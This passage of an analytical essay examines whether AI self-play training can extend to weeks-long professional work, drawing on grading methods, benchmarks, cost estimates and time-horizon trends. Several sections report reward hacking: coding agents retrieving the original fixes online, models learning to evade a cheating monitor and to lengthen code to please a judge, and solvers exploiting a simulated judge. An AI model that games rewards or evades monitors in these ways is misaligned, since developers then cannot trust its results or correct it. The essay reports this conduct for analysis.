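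For comparison, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6 turns to complete an AppWorld task. It gives an average of 62.8 turns for the software issues in SWE-Bench. A whole training step for Explorer-Zero's solver takes about 200 seconds on eight processors, so a single attempt can last only minutes. These tasks are much longer than a mathematics question but far shorter than work that takes weeks.

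### Reports, designs and negotiations

Liu and colleagues say their method needs an environment that software can reset, record and compare, which rules out the live web. Many kinds of professional work meet one or two of these conditions.

For a **report** such as the heat-pump study, software could restore the same folder of documents before each attempt and save the files at every stage, but it could not reset a conversation with a distributor in Kraków. Comparing the saved files is the harder problem, because it would again reward resemblance instead of quality. The proposer could avoid this by including its assumptions in the instructions, such as the growth rate and the year subsidies end. The result could then be checked, but the proposer would already have made the important judgements, as it did with the songs.

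A **design** is more promising if a simulator can test it. Suppose the proposer designs a wall bracket for a heat pump, and the simulator shows that it weighs 3 kilograms and supports 200 kilograms. The solver could pass with any bracket that is no heavier and at least as strong. This is like Bob's test in StarCraft, and the proposer's bracket proves that both limits can be met at once. Partial credit would need care, because a solid block of steel would earn half the marks for strength alone. The simulator would also miss anything it wasn't set up to measure, such as how easily an installer can reach the bolts.

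When the solver negotiates with a distributor for a manufacturer, the distributor is part of the environment. The software could save every message and offer, but it could not reset a real person's memory, trust or patience, so the distributor would have to be simulated. The software could score the final contract by its value to the manufacturer and require the solver to do at least as well as the proposer. Saved states from the middle of the talks would be much less useful, because an early price cut might be a mistake or the move that secures the deal. Rewarding the solver for matching that cut would teach it to lower prices even when doing so doesn't help.

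A solver could also learn to exploit weaknesses in a simulated distributor, such as a habit of accepting any offer after three refusals. Zhou and colleagues trained their agent partly on customer-service tasks in which the same small Llama model played the customer, then tested it with GPT-4o in that role. Success rose from 8.9 to 13.0 per cent on retail requests and from 2.5 to 4.2 per cent on airline requests. So some of the training carried over to a different simulated customer, but these requests had a correct result that software could look up in a database.

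## How long pieces of work are graded now

A self-play loop for work like the heat-pump study would need a score for a finished product that has no exact answer and no final state to match. Most teams that grade such products do it to test agents. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, also trained coding agents on the grades. The team sets three requirements for a reward:

- **Scalability:** it is cheap enough to compute for every training attempt.
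- **Faithfulness:** it reflects what the user wanted, not a narrow substitute.
- **Robustness:** it stays accurate on unusual work, and while a model is learning to maximise it.

A grading method should be fast, faithful to what the user wanted, and hard to exploit, but most methods meet only two of these requirements. Software tests are fast and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wanted. Language-model judges are fast and can be faithful, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to exploit, but they are too slow to grade every attempt. The team tried four sources of reward, starting with software tests.

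### Tests and a monitor for cheating

The test-based tasks come from real code changes on GitHub. The team restores the code to its state before the change and uses software to check that the tests fail on the old code and pass once the real change is applied. The model earns a reward if its own version passes the tests.

Those checks don't show that the tests match the request. Some requests were a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion, and some tests required the output to reproduce the original programmer's typos. The team built an agent to look for such problems and found that bad tasks were most common among those the model never solved.

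Models also cheated, for example by finding the original fix online. In one set of training attempts, the model retrieved a solution in 4.3 per cent of attempts, and 72.3 per cent of those passed, compared with 60.0 per cent overall. The team therefore added a monitor that searches the record of each attempt for suspicious actions and lowers the reward when it finds them. Periodically during training, a reviewing agent looks for new ways of cheating and adds them to the monitor's list.

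The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. The first two columns of results count all passes, including those with a flagged shortcut.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
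| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored model passed more often on every benchmark, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen it. With monitoring, flagged passes fell on average from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent. But the model learned to avoid being flagged by the same monitor that defines a clean pass, so a trick the monitor missed would count as honest work.

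### Rubrics and a judge that uses the page

Tests can't show whether a web page looks good, so the team wrote rubrics for 671 web-design tasks, averaging 26 criteria each. A judge applied them to the code and screenshots. It ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, it agreed with people only 34 to 41 per cent of the time, which is close to chance if a tie counts as a third possible verdict.

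Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide many wrong verdicts, but GRPO compares attempts at a single task. Random errors might only slow training, as they did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. But this judge was also consistently biased, and the model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code.

The team addressed this with a judge that uses the page. One model plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and the judge scores the recording together with the code. Training with these scores as the reward gave better test results than training with judges that saw only code and screenshots, and the code stopped growing. In a separate experiment, the team used the interactive judge to select from four versions of each page and fine-tuned a model on the selected pages. The model's score on a test graded by people rose from 78 to 84. The experiment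 had no comparison model trained on randomly selected pages, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the judge.

Using the page helps because the judge can observe whether some criteria are met, such as whether a menu opens. A judge of the heat-pump study could change the growth rate in the spreadsheet and see whether the five-year totals update, but it would still have to decide whether the growth rate was plausible.

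### What users' replies reveal

The person who made a request can best judge whether the result meets it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. After the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. Satisfied users usually moved on to the next request.

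Simple ways of using these labels were unreliable. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sessions gave an average score of 41.8 per cent on three software benchmarks. Even work that users had criticised evidently contains a lot worth learning, since leaving it out lowered the average to 37.2. Giving it half weight lowered the average from 41.8 to 35.1, but a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4.

A method called Span-KTO did better. For each passage of work that a user praised or criticised, it calculates

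r = sum over tokens of [log P(token now) − log P(token before training)]

Training raises *r* for praised passages and lowers it for criticised ones, relative to a running average. This method scored 59.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1 per cent on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8 per cent.

Users can only criticise what they notice, so they may reply neutrally to work with a hidden bug. Self-play also has no user. The proposer could act as one, but its replies would be a model's judgement of whether an invented user was satisfied.

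### An agent that inspects a whole program

The team's fourth source of reward comes closest to grading long work. The task is to build a complete software project from a written specification that leaves most of the design open. An evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, inspects and runs the program, and gives an overall score.

The researchers tested the evaluator on 104 such tasks, with up to four attempts at each, by comparing its scores with the results of existing test suites. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested individual functions in programs that would not start. Some repaired the program before grading it or gave reasons to discount failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the best attempt from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent, but a still more detailed version lowered it to 59.6 per cent.

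The best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the best attempt on 70.4 per cent of tasks. The researchers had selected attempts with widely varying test results, which should have made this easier. The evaluators' absolute scores were also too high. A score of 8 was supposed to mean that a program was good enough overall, but with each of the four evaluators, programs that scored 8 or more averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the test suites.

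The researchers then used an evaluator to select training data for a smaller model, which had scored 11.4 before training.

| Training data | Examples | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 20.3 | 21.2 | 21.6* | – |
| Evaluator's selection | 9,139 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 23.5* | – |
| Everything | 19,050 | 20.8 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 24.8 |

*These runs ended at step 426.

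Training on the evaluator's selection gave a final score 1.9 points higher than training on the random one. This is weak evidence that the evaluator helped, because the score of the run on all the data fell by 2 points and then rose by 3.6 between checkpoints. Training on all the data gave the highest score but took more computation.

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as a model improves, so the verifier has to improve with it. The experiment with the cheating monitor supports this, since the team kept updating the monitor during training. For whole programs, improving the verifier alongside the model remains a proposal. The evaluator only selected examples for fine-tuning, so the model could not learn the evaluator's weaknesses over many rounds of reinforcement learning.

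### Professional projects graded by people

The Qwen experiments all involve software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work, with 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and some had taken more than 100.

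Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The researchers first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

The evaluators agreed on 94.4 per cent of these decisions, but high agreement was to be expected because almost all the work was bad. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, and two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of submissions at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The comparisons between two agents' work are more informative. With three possible verdicts, evaluators agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and chose opposite winners only 5.9 per cent of the time.

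These results date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to current agents. Many of the failures were also easy to spot. More than a third of submissions were incomplete and 17.6 per cent had corrupted files. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

### Professional projects graded by scripts

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids human graders by choosing work that software can check. The benchmark's 1,490 tasks cover 55 fields and are based on projects that took experts days or weeks. For most tasks, a script compares the agent's files with the expert's, often after a basic test such as whether the file opens. For a minority, a language model judges things like video clips by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

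In one task, an agent had to simulate the flow of plastic into a mould and report figures such as pressure and cycle time. It set up the simulation but estimated some of the figures instead of reading them from the results. The grading script, which allowed an error of 1 per cent, gave the work 0.476 out of 1. A judge without the reference figures might have accepted plausible estimates.

In the June 2026 results, the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0 per cent of the public tasks. It passed 38.1 per cent of the easiest group and none of the 38 hardest tasks. No system passed more than one of those 38. Each attempt had a five-hour limit.

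Scripts give the same file the same score every time, but they restrict which tasks the benchmark can include. The researchers reject the task of designing a game with monsters because there is nothing definite to check, and prefer asking the solver to reproduce an existing game. The equivalent for the heat-pump study would be to reconstruct a consultancy's spreadsheet from its stated assumptions, but someone other than the solver would again have made the important judgements.

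### Two research papers and their expert reviewers

When nobody else has published an answer to a research question, graders have no reference answer to compare the work with. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned to reviewers who already knew the questions well. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

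The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing that made it hard to see what mattered. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but rejected those hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

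A program could confirm that the experiments ran and that the numbers in the paper matched their output. A simple check would also have shown that both papers exceeded the conference's length limit. But a reviewer can't see that a dataset is too small or artificial to settle the question without knowing what would count as good evidence, which had taken the authors months to work out.

Language-model reviewers also detected more than a program could. The two agents had AI tools review their drafts over dozens of rounds, and those reviews raised many of the problems the authors later found. No review recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings, and neither changed its basic approach after the first ten hours.

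This is partly encouraging for self-play, because a model can detect some serious faults in research. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record, so the experiment doesn't show that these tools would recognise a good paper. A training loop would also need scores that rank failed papers by quality. The solver would learn to add caveats if they alone raised the score.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model.

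### Unclear requests, costly reviews and delayed faults

Three different difficulties make long work hard to grade, and a better judge would not solve all of them.

**The request leaves out details that affect the grade.** The heat-pump maker asks whether to enter the Polish market, but may not say how large a loss it could bear or whether it would consider a local partner. Two careful reviewers could make different assumptions about these and reach opposite verdicts on the same study. As the Qwen team points out, people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. A grader could ask a real client for the missing details, but the client in self-play is imaginary, so there is no one to ask.

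Reviewing work takes time even when the request is precise, because someone has to trace the sources, check the calculations and consider what is missing. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index needed only 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a project, partly because bad work is quick to reject. The expert comparisons in *GDPval* took much longer, and Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews as thorough as theirs take days.

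Quicker reviews can be unreliable even when experts do them. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. More time and better-matched reviewers would help, but a training run needs thousands of grades.

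**Some faults, such as an inaccurate demand forecast, appear only when people use the work.** Mazeika and colleagues leave out work that can't be judged until later, such as improving a website's position in search results.

Making the agent use its own work can reveal such faults sooner. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents keep building on code they wrote in earlier steps. Each step has its own tests, and most also repeat checks of earlier behaviour. A clumsy design that passes at first can cause a failure later, when the agent has to extend it.

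Simulation can also shorten the wait. *CEO-Bench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated company, where feedback is noisy and some investments pay off only much later. Because the simulation runs quickly, the score can include the later consequences of early decisions. But the simulator has to model those consequences correctly. To grade the heat-pump study this way, somebody would first have to decide how Polish households would respond to prices and subsidies, which is much of what the client was paying to find out.

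## Whether self-play can reach work that takes weeks

None of the self-play systems described so far trained on tasks as long as a three-week market study. People who think self-play could get that far differ on whether the score would come from a judge, from checks on parts of the work, or from what happens when somebody uses it. If skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, training may not need a score for long work at all.

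### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives a general reason for doubt. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a result is to check, the easier it is to train AI to produce it. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and the heat-pump study has none of them in full.

| Property | What it requires | The heat-pump study |
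|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Reviewers agree about the sums but may disagree about the recommendation |
| Fast to verify | A check takes seconds | A careful review takes hours, and testing the forecast takes years |
| Scalable to verify | Many checks can run at once | Only if a language model does the checking |
| Low noise | The score closely follows quality | Experts often disagree |
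| Continuous reward | Ranking many solutions is easy | An expert can compare two studies, but ranking sixteen is slow |

Wei also describes tasks that take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it works would take years. The study has both problems, since it contains hundreds of claims to trace and a forecast that can't be checked until enough time has passed.

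Preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics problem. A consultancy could research the Polish market thoroughly once and use the results to check hundreds of attempts at the same study. That would speed up the factual checks, but not the judgement of the recommendation. The consultancy would also have to repeat the research for every new market, and self-play is meant to avoid preparing each task by hand.

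As evidence for his law, Wei notes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to verify struggle to become popular, so this record includes few of the tasks that would test the law. The November 2026 survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* has a similar limitation. Yu and colleagues sorted self-play studies by subject, found them concentrated in verifiable domains, and attributed this to verifier's law. But researchers may simply prefer mathematics and code because they can measure progress there, so the scarcity of studies in other domains doesn't show that self-play fails in them.

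SCOPE and J-Zero did improve models without an exact verifier, so the law is better read as a claim that such training is difficult, not impossible. The survey gives further reasons to expect difficulty on long tasks. In scientific discovery, feedback is rare and late, subtasks depend on one another, and it may take many experiments to learn how to judge a result.

### Is judging easier than producing?

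If judging work is much easier than producing it, a model could reliably grade work that it cannot yet do well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes a view of this kind to Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification. Christiano has summarised it as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth doesn't share the view and thinks this difference may underlie many of their other disagreements about AI.

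A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of someone who wants the best fridge for their own long-term values. No one can check the choice, because the buyer cannot state precisely enough what they want. The heat-pump maker's unstated limit on losses causes the same difficulty. Some problems in computer science, by contrast, are hard to check even though they are stated exactly.

Christiano's view is more convincing for confirming errors than for judging overall quality. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a study misread a tariff, although finding the right tariff may have taken an hour. But if one study forecasts sales of 40,000 units and another 70,000, and neither contains an obvious mistake, the reviewer has to redo much of the forecasting to tell which is better. A judge that only catches mistakes would help at first, while the solver makes many, but would help little once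 the solver makes few.

Tests of language models as judges give mixed results. Yu and colleagues' test of length bias also covered misleading formatting and tone. Averaged over all three, judges given a rubric picked the better answer 64 to 84 per cent of the time, so even the best was wrong about one time in six.

METR tested judgement more directly in the evaluations it updated in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models did worse than people at one of the tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. Philosophy is very different from market research, but both require a judge to decide how good an argument is without an answer key.

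### Checking the parts

Even when no program can grade a study as a whole, a program or a model can check many things in it. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that writers will attach machine-checked lists to their documents, covering points such as factual accuracy, logical consistency and readability. He expects other knowledge workers to follow mathematicians, who check proofs with Lean, and programmers, who run tests. *Rethinking verifiability* adds that an agent can benefit from creating its own checks for subproblems as it works.

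These checks would probably improve the heat-pump study, but using them as the reward is riskier, because every section can pass even when the study's conclusion is wrong. Suppose the demand section counts air conditioners that can also heat, and puts the market at 100,000 units a year. The competitor section leaves them out and finds that existing firms sell 60,000. Both figures have good sources and both sections are well argued, so each section passes, but the recommendation then describes 40,000 units of unmet demand that do not exist.

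Another check could compare the two definitions. A study with 30 parts has 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs, which a language model could compare in a reasonable time. This would catch contradictions but not a study that consistently answers the wrong question, for example by recommending a Polish subsidiary to a client that can afford only a local distributor. In J-Zero, assembled answers at first lost most comparisons with answers written in one pass, which also suggests that combining the parts is a separate skill.

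### Skills from shorter tasks

The most hopeful argument for self-play is that models might learn to do long work from shorter tasks, so the long work would never need to be scored. People landed on the Moon using what they had learned from shorter projects, without practising on thousands of earlier landings. Absolute Zero improved at mathematics by practising on code, and Noam Brown's example of Deep Research suggests that training can produce good reports even though they are hard to verify.

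OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, offers some evidence about longer tasks. The company estimated how often agents completed its own research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates rose for both short and long tasks, and proportionally more for the long ones. In October, agents succeeded at 46 per cent of short tasks and 35 per cent of long ones. If a long task were two short ones in a row with independent chances of success, the long-task rate would have been only 0.46², or 21 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

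These figures come from the company that makes the agents, and eight hours is far short of three weeks. Some skills may also be hard to practise on short tasks, such as noticing in the third week that an assumption from the first was wrong, and being willing to redo the work. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days to write a research paper, and the agents did not change their basic approach after the first ten hours.

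### Profit as the score

Real-world results could replace the judge as the source of reward. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton have called for an "era of experience" in which models learn less from human data and more from their own interactions. Yu and colleagues place self-play within this era. For commercial work, profit is an obvious measure of success. An owner could give an agent some capital, wait a year, check that it had broken no laws, and reward it according to what it had earned, without needing to understand its plans.

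Profit is hard to fake for long and can reflect faults that no reviewer noticed, but it is a poor training signal for the heat-pump study. If the study recommends staying out of Poland and the client follows the advice, nobody learns what entering would have earned. If the client does enter, its profit depends on the weather, gas prices and its salespeople as well as on the study.

Suppose a good study raises the chance of a profitable market entry from 50 to 60 per cent. Researchers would need the results of nearly 400 entries based on good studies, and as many based on ordinary ones, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If each training update had to wait a year for results, 60 updates would take 60 years.

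Profit is a suitable reward for work that produces quick and frequent results, such as setting prices in an online shop. For slower work, a laboratory could train a model on short-term results or on a simulated business like the one in *CEO-Bench*, and use real long-term results only as an occasional test.

### Tasks nobody needs

Even with a good score, the proposer would still choose the tasks, and without examples it tends to return to subjects familiar from its earlier training. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The most varied set, from DeepSeek-V4, had the equivalent of about 12 kinds. A collection of 175 existing requests had 20, and when a proposer was given that collection as a guide, its requests had 29.

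METR's November tests suggest that designing useful tasks is hard as well. Models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation is close to a proposer's job, because it requires a task worth doing and a way to tell whether it was done well. METR's staff have high standards, and a task can be good practice without being a useful evaluation. Still, a proposer for the heat-pump study has to imagine a client with a real decision to make, and there is no actual client to say when a question is pointless.

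Invalid tasks do more harm if they pile up. Pu and colleagues' leaky gate shows that training can fail suddenly once enough of them get through. A gate for market studies could not run a task to check whether it is valid.

### What a training run would cost

Suppose a laboratory decided to train on market studies anyway and had experts grade every attempt. All the figures that follow are illustrative. It updates the solver 60 times, as in SCOPE's main runs, with 8 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task:

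60 × 8 × 16 = 7,680 attempts

If an expert needs four hours to review a study, grading takes

7,680 × 4 = 30,720 hours

or 16 years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $3.1 million. A leading developer could afford that. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, argues that such a company could reasonably spend $1 billion on training environments, meaning tasks together with the software that runs and scores attempts.

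The attempts could cost more than the reviews. Each agent in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had $3,000 for model use, and 7,680 attempts at that price would cost $23 million. Greenblatt's estimate for a long software attempt in 2025 was only 10 cents to a dollar, so the cost depends heavily on how long the agent works and how much it reads.

Time may be the tighter limit. If each attempt takes six days and each update waits for the one before, 60 updates take 360 days. Each update also needs 128 reviews from people who know the heating market. Starting new attempts before the grades arrive would save time, but the solver would learn from attempts made by an older version of itself.

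All this covers only 480 tasks, less than a tenth of the number SCOPE's solver trained on in a single round, and doesn't include training the proposer. Training it by measuring solve rates for 8 candidate tasks per update, with 8 attempts at each, would add 3,840 attempts and another 15,360 hours of review.

A language-model judge would remove most of the reviewing. Suppose one study in ten is acceptable and the judge is right 84 per cent of the time for both good and bad studies. The 84 per cent figure is the best average from Yu and colleagues' test with rubrics, although that test used pairs of answers chosen to mislead. In the table, experts are treated as always right.

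| Who grades | Expert hours | Expert cost | Bad studies accepted | Good studies rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade everything | 30,720 | $3.1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 0 | 0 | 1,106 | 123 |
| Judge, with experts regrading a random 5% | 1,536 | $154,000 | 1,051 | 117 |
| Judge, with experts regrading all it accepts | 7,004 | $700,000 | 0 | 123 |

The judge alone accepts 1,106 bad studies and 645 good ones, so 63 per cent of the rewarded work is bad. If the judge's errors were random, training would still favour good work according to the threshold that Rad and colleagues derived, because the judge accepts a much larger share of good studies than of bad ones. But a judge's errors usually follow a pattern that the solver can learn to exploit, so the 16 per cent error rate would probably rise during training.

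Random audits correct few of the errors directly and are more useful as a warning. If a share *q* of studies use some trick, the chance that *n* audits all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

Regrading 5 per cent means about 32 audits in every five updates. The chance of missing a trick is then about 3 per cent if it appears in one study in ten, and 72 per cent if it appears in one in a hundred, so the rarer trick may spread before anyone sees it. An audit also helps only if the expert recognises the trick and the laboratory can change the judge.

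Having experts regrade everything the judge accepts looks better in the table, since a trick earns no reward unless the judge accepts it. But the experts' hours grow as the solver learns what the judge accepts, and would return to 30,720 if the judge came to accept every study.

Experts make mistakes too, so human review doesn't guarantee an accurate reward. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed on which product was better 71 per cent of the time. If both were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 82 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the judge in this example. The main advantage of human review is that experts are likely to make different mistakes from the judge, so a solver that fools one may not fool the other.

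### What time horizons show

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing quickly. METR (2026) estimated in January that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR later listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on its results page, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using.

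METR's January estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days, using only models released since 2024, to 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, so reaching three working weeks, or 120 hours, would take 3.3 more doublings. At those rates, that would happen between about the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

The starting point is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a consistent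 error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 120-hour horizon on this scale would still not mean that an agent could do the heat-pump study. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. In the heat-pump study, by contrast, the agent has to interview distributors, stay within a budget, and avoid offending a possible partner. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals in real workplaces can change during a project. METR's November update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to address these differences.

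In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to estimate that agents reach an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by timing a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Naam's comparison also uses a stricter success rate than the 12-hour figure, and METR's own 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Even so, progress on benchmarks seems to overstate how long agents can work reliably on their own.

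### Whether better tasks would beat the trend

A proposer that wrote excellent tasks would give developers better training environments, but Greenblatt argues that better environments alone will not push progress above its existing trend. In his view, developers were already improving their environments while the trend was forming, so further improvements help sustain it. Many advances look large enough to break the trend when they arrive, but progress would slow without a steady supply of them.

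He considers the objection that models will soon build high-quality environments for themselves, which is close to what self-play is meant to achieve. He expects this to happen gradually, because models will help people build environments long before they can do it alone. In 2025 he guessed that models would need an 80 per cent horizon of at least 24 hours to work mostly alone, which was perhaps three years away. He accepts that models training in environments they build themselves could eventually speed up progress, and that an unexpected breakthrough could do so sooner.

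Progress at Anthropic has since been faster than Greenblatt expected. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). This counts against his broader expectation of steady progress. It is weaker evidence about environments, because much of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, which could have helped with any part of their work.

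For the same reason, a longer horizon is not evidence for self-play. Horizons can lengthen because developers train larger models, buy more human-written tasks, improve the software around an agent, do research faster with AI assistance, or spend more on reinforcement learning of any kind. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. This implies that reinforcement learning's rising share explains some of the recent fast growth.

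Yu and colleagues' survey includes no system that uses self-play on open-ended tasks lasting several days. Laboratories publish little about how they train their leading models, so one may have tried it privately. To show that self-play was the reason a model could handle longer tasks, a laboratory would have to train two copies of the model with equal computation, one on tasks it proposed itself and one on tasks written by people, then test both on long tasks that neither had seen. Explorer-Zero's developers compared the two kinds of task in this way, but their tasks took an agent only minutes.
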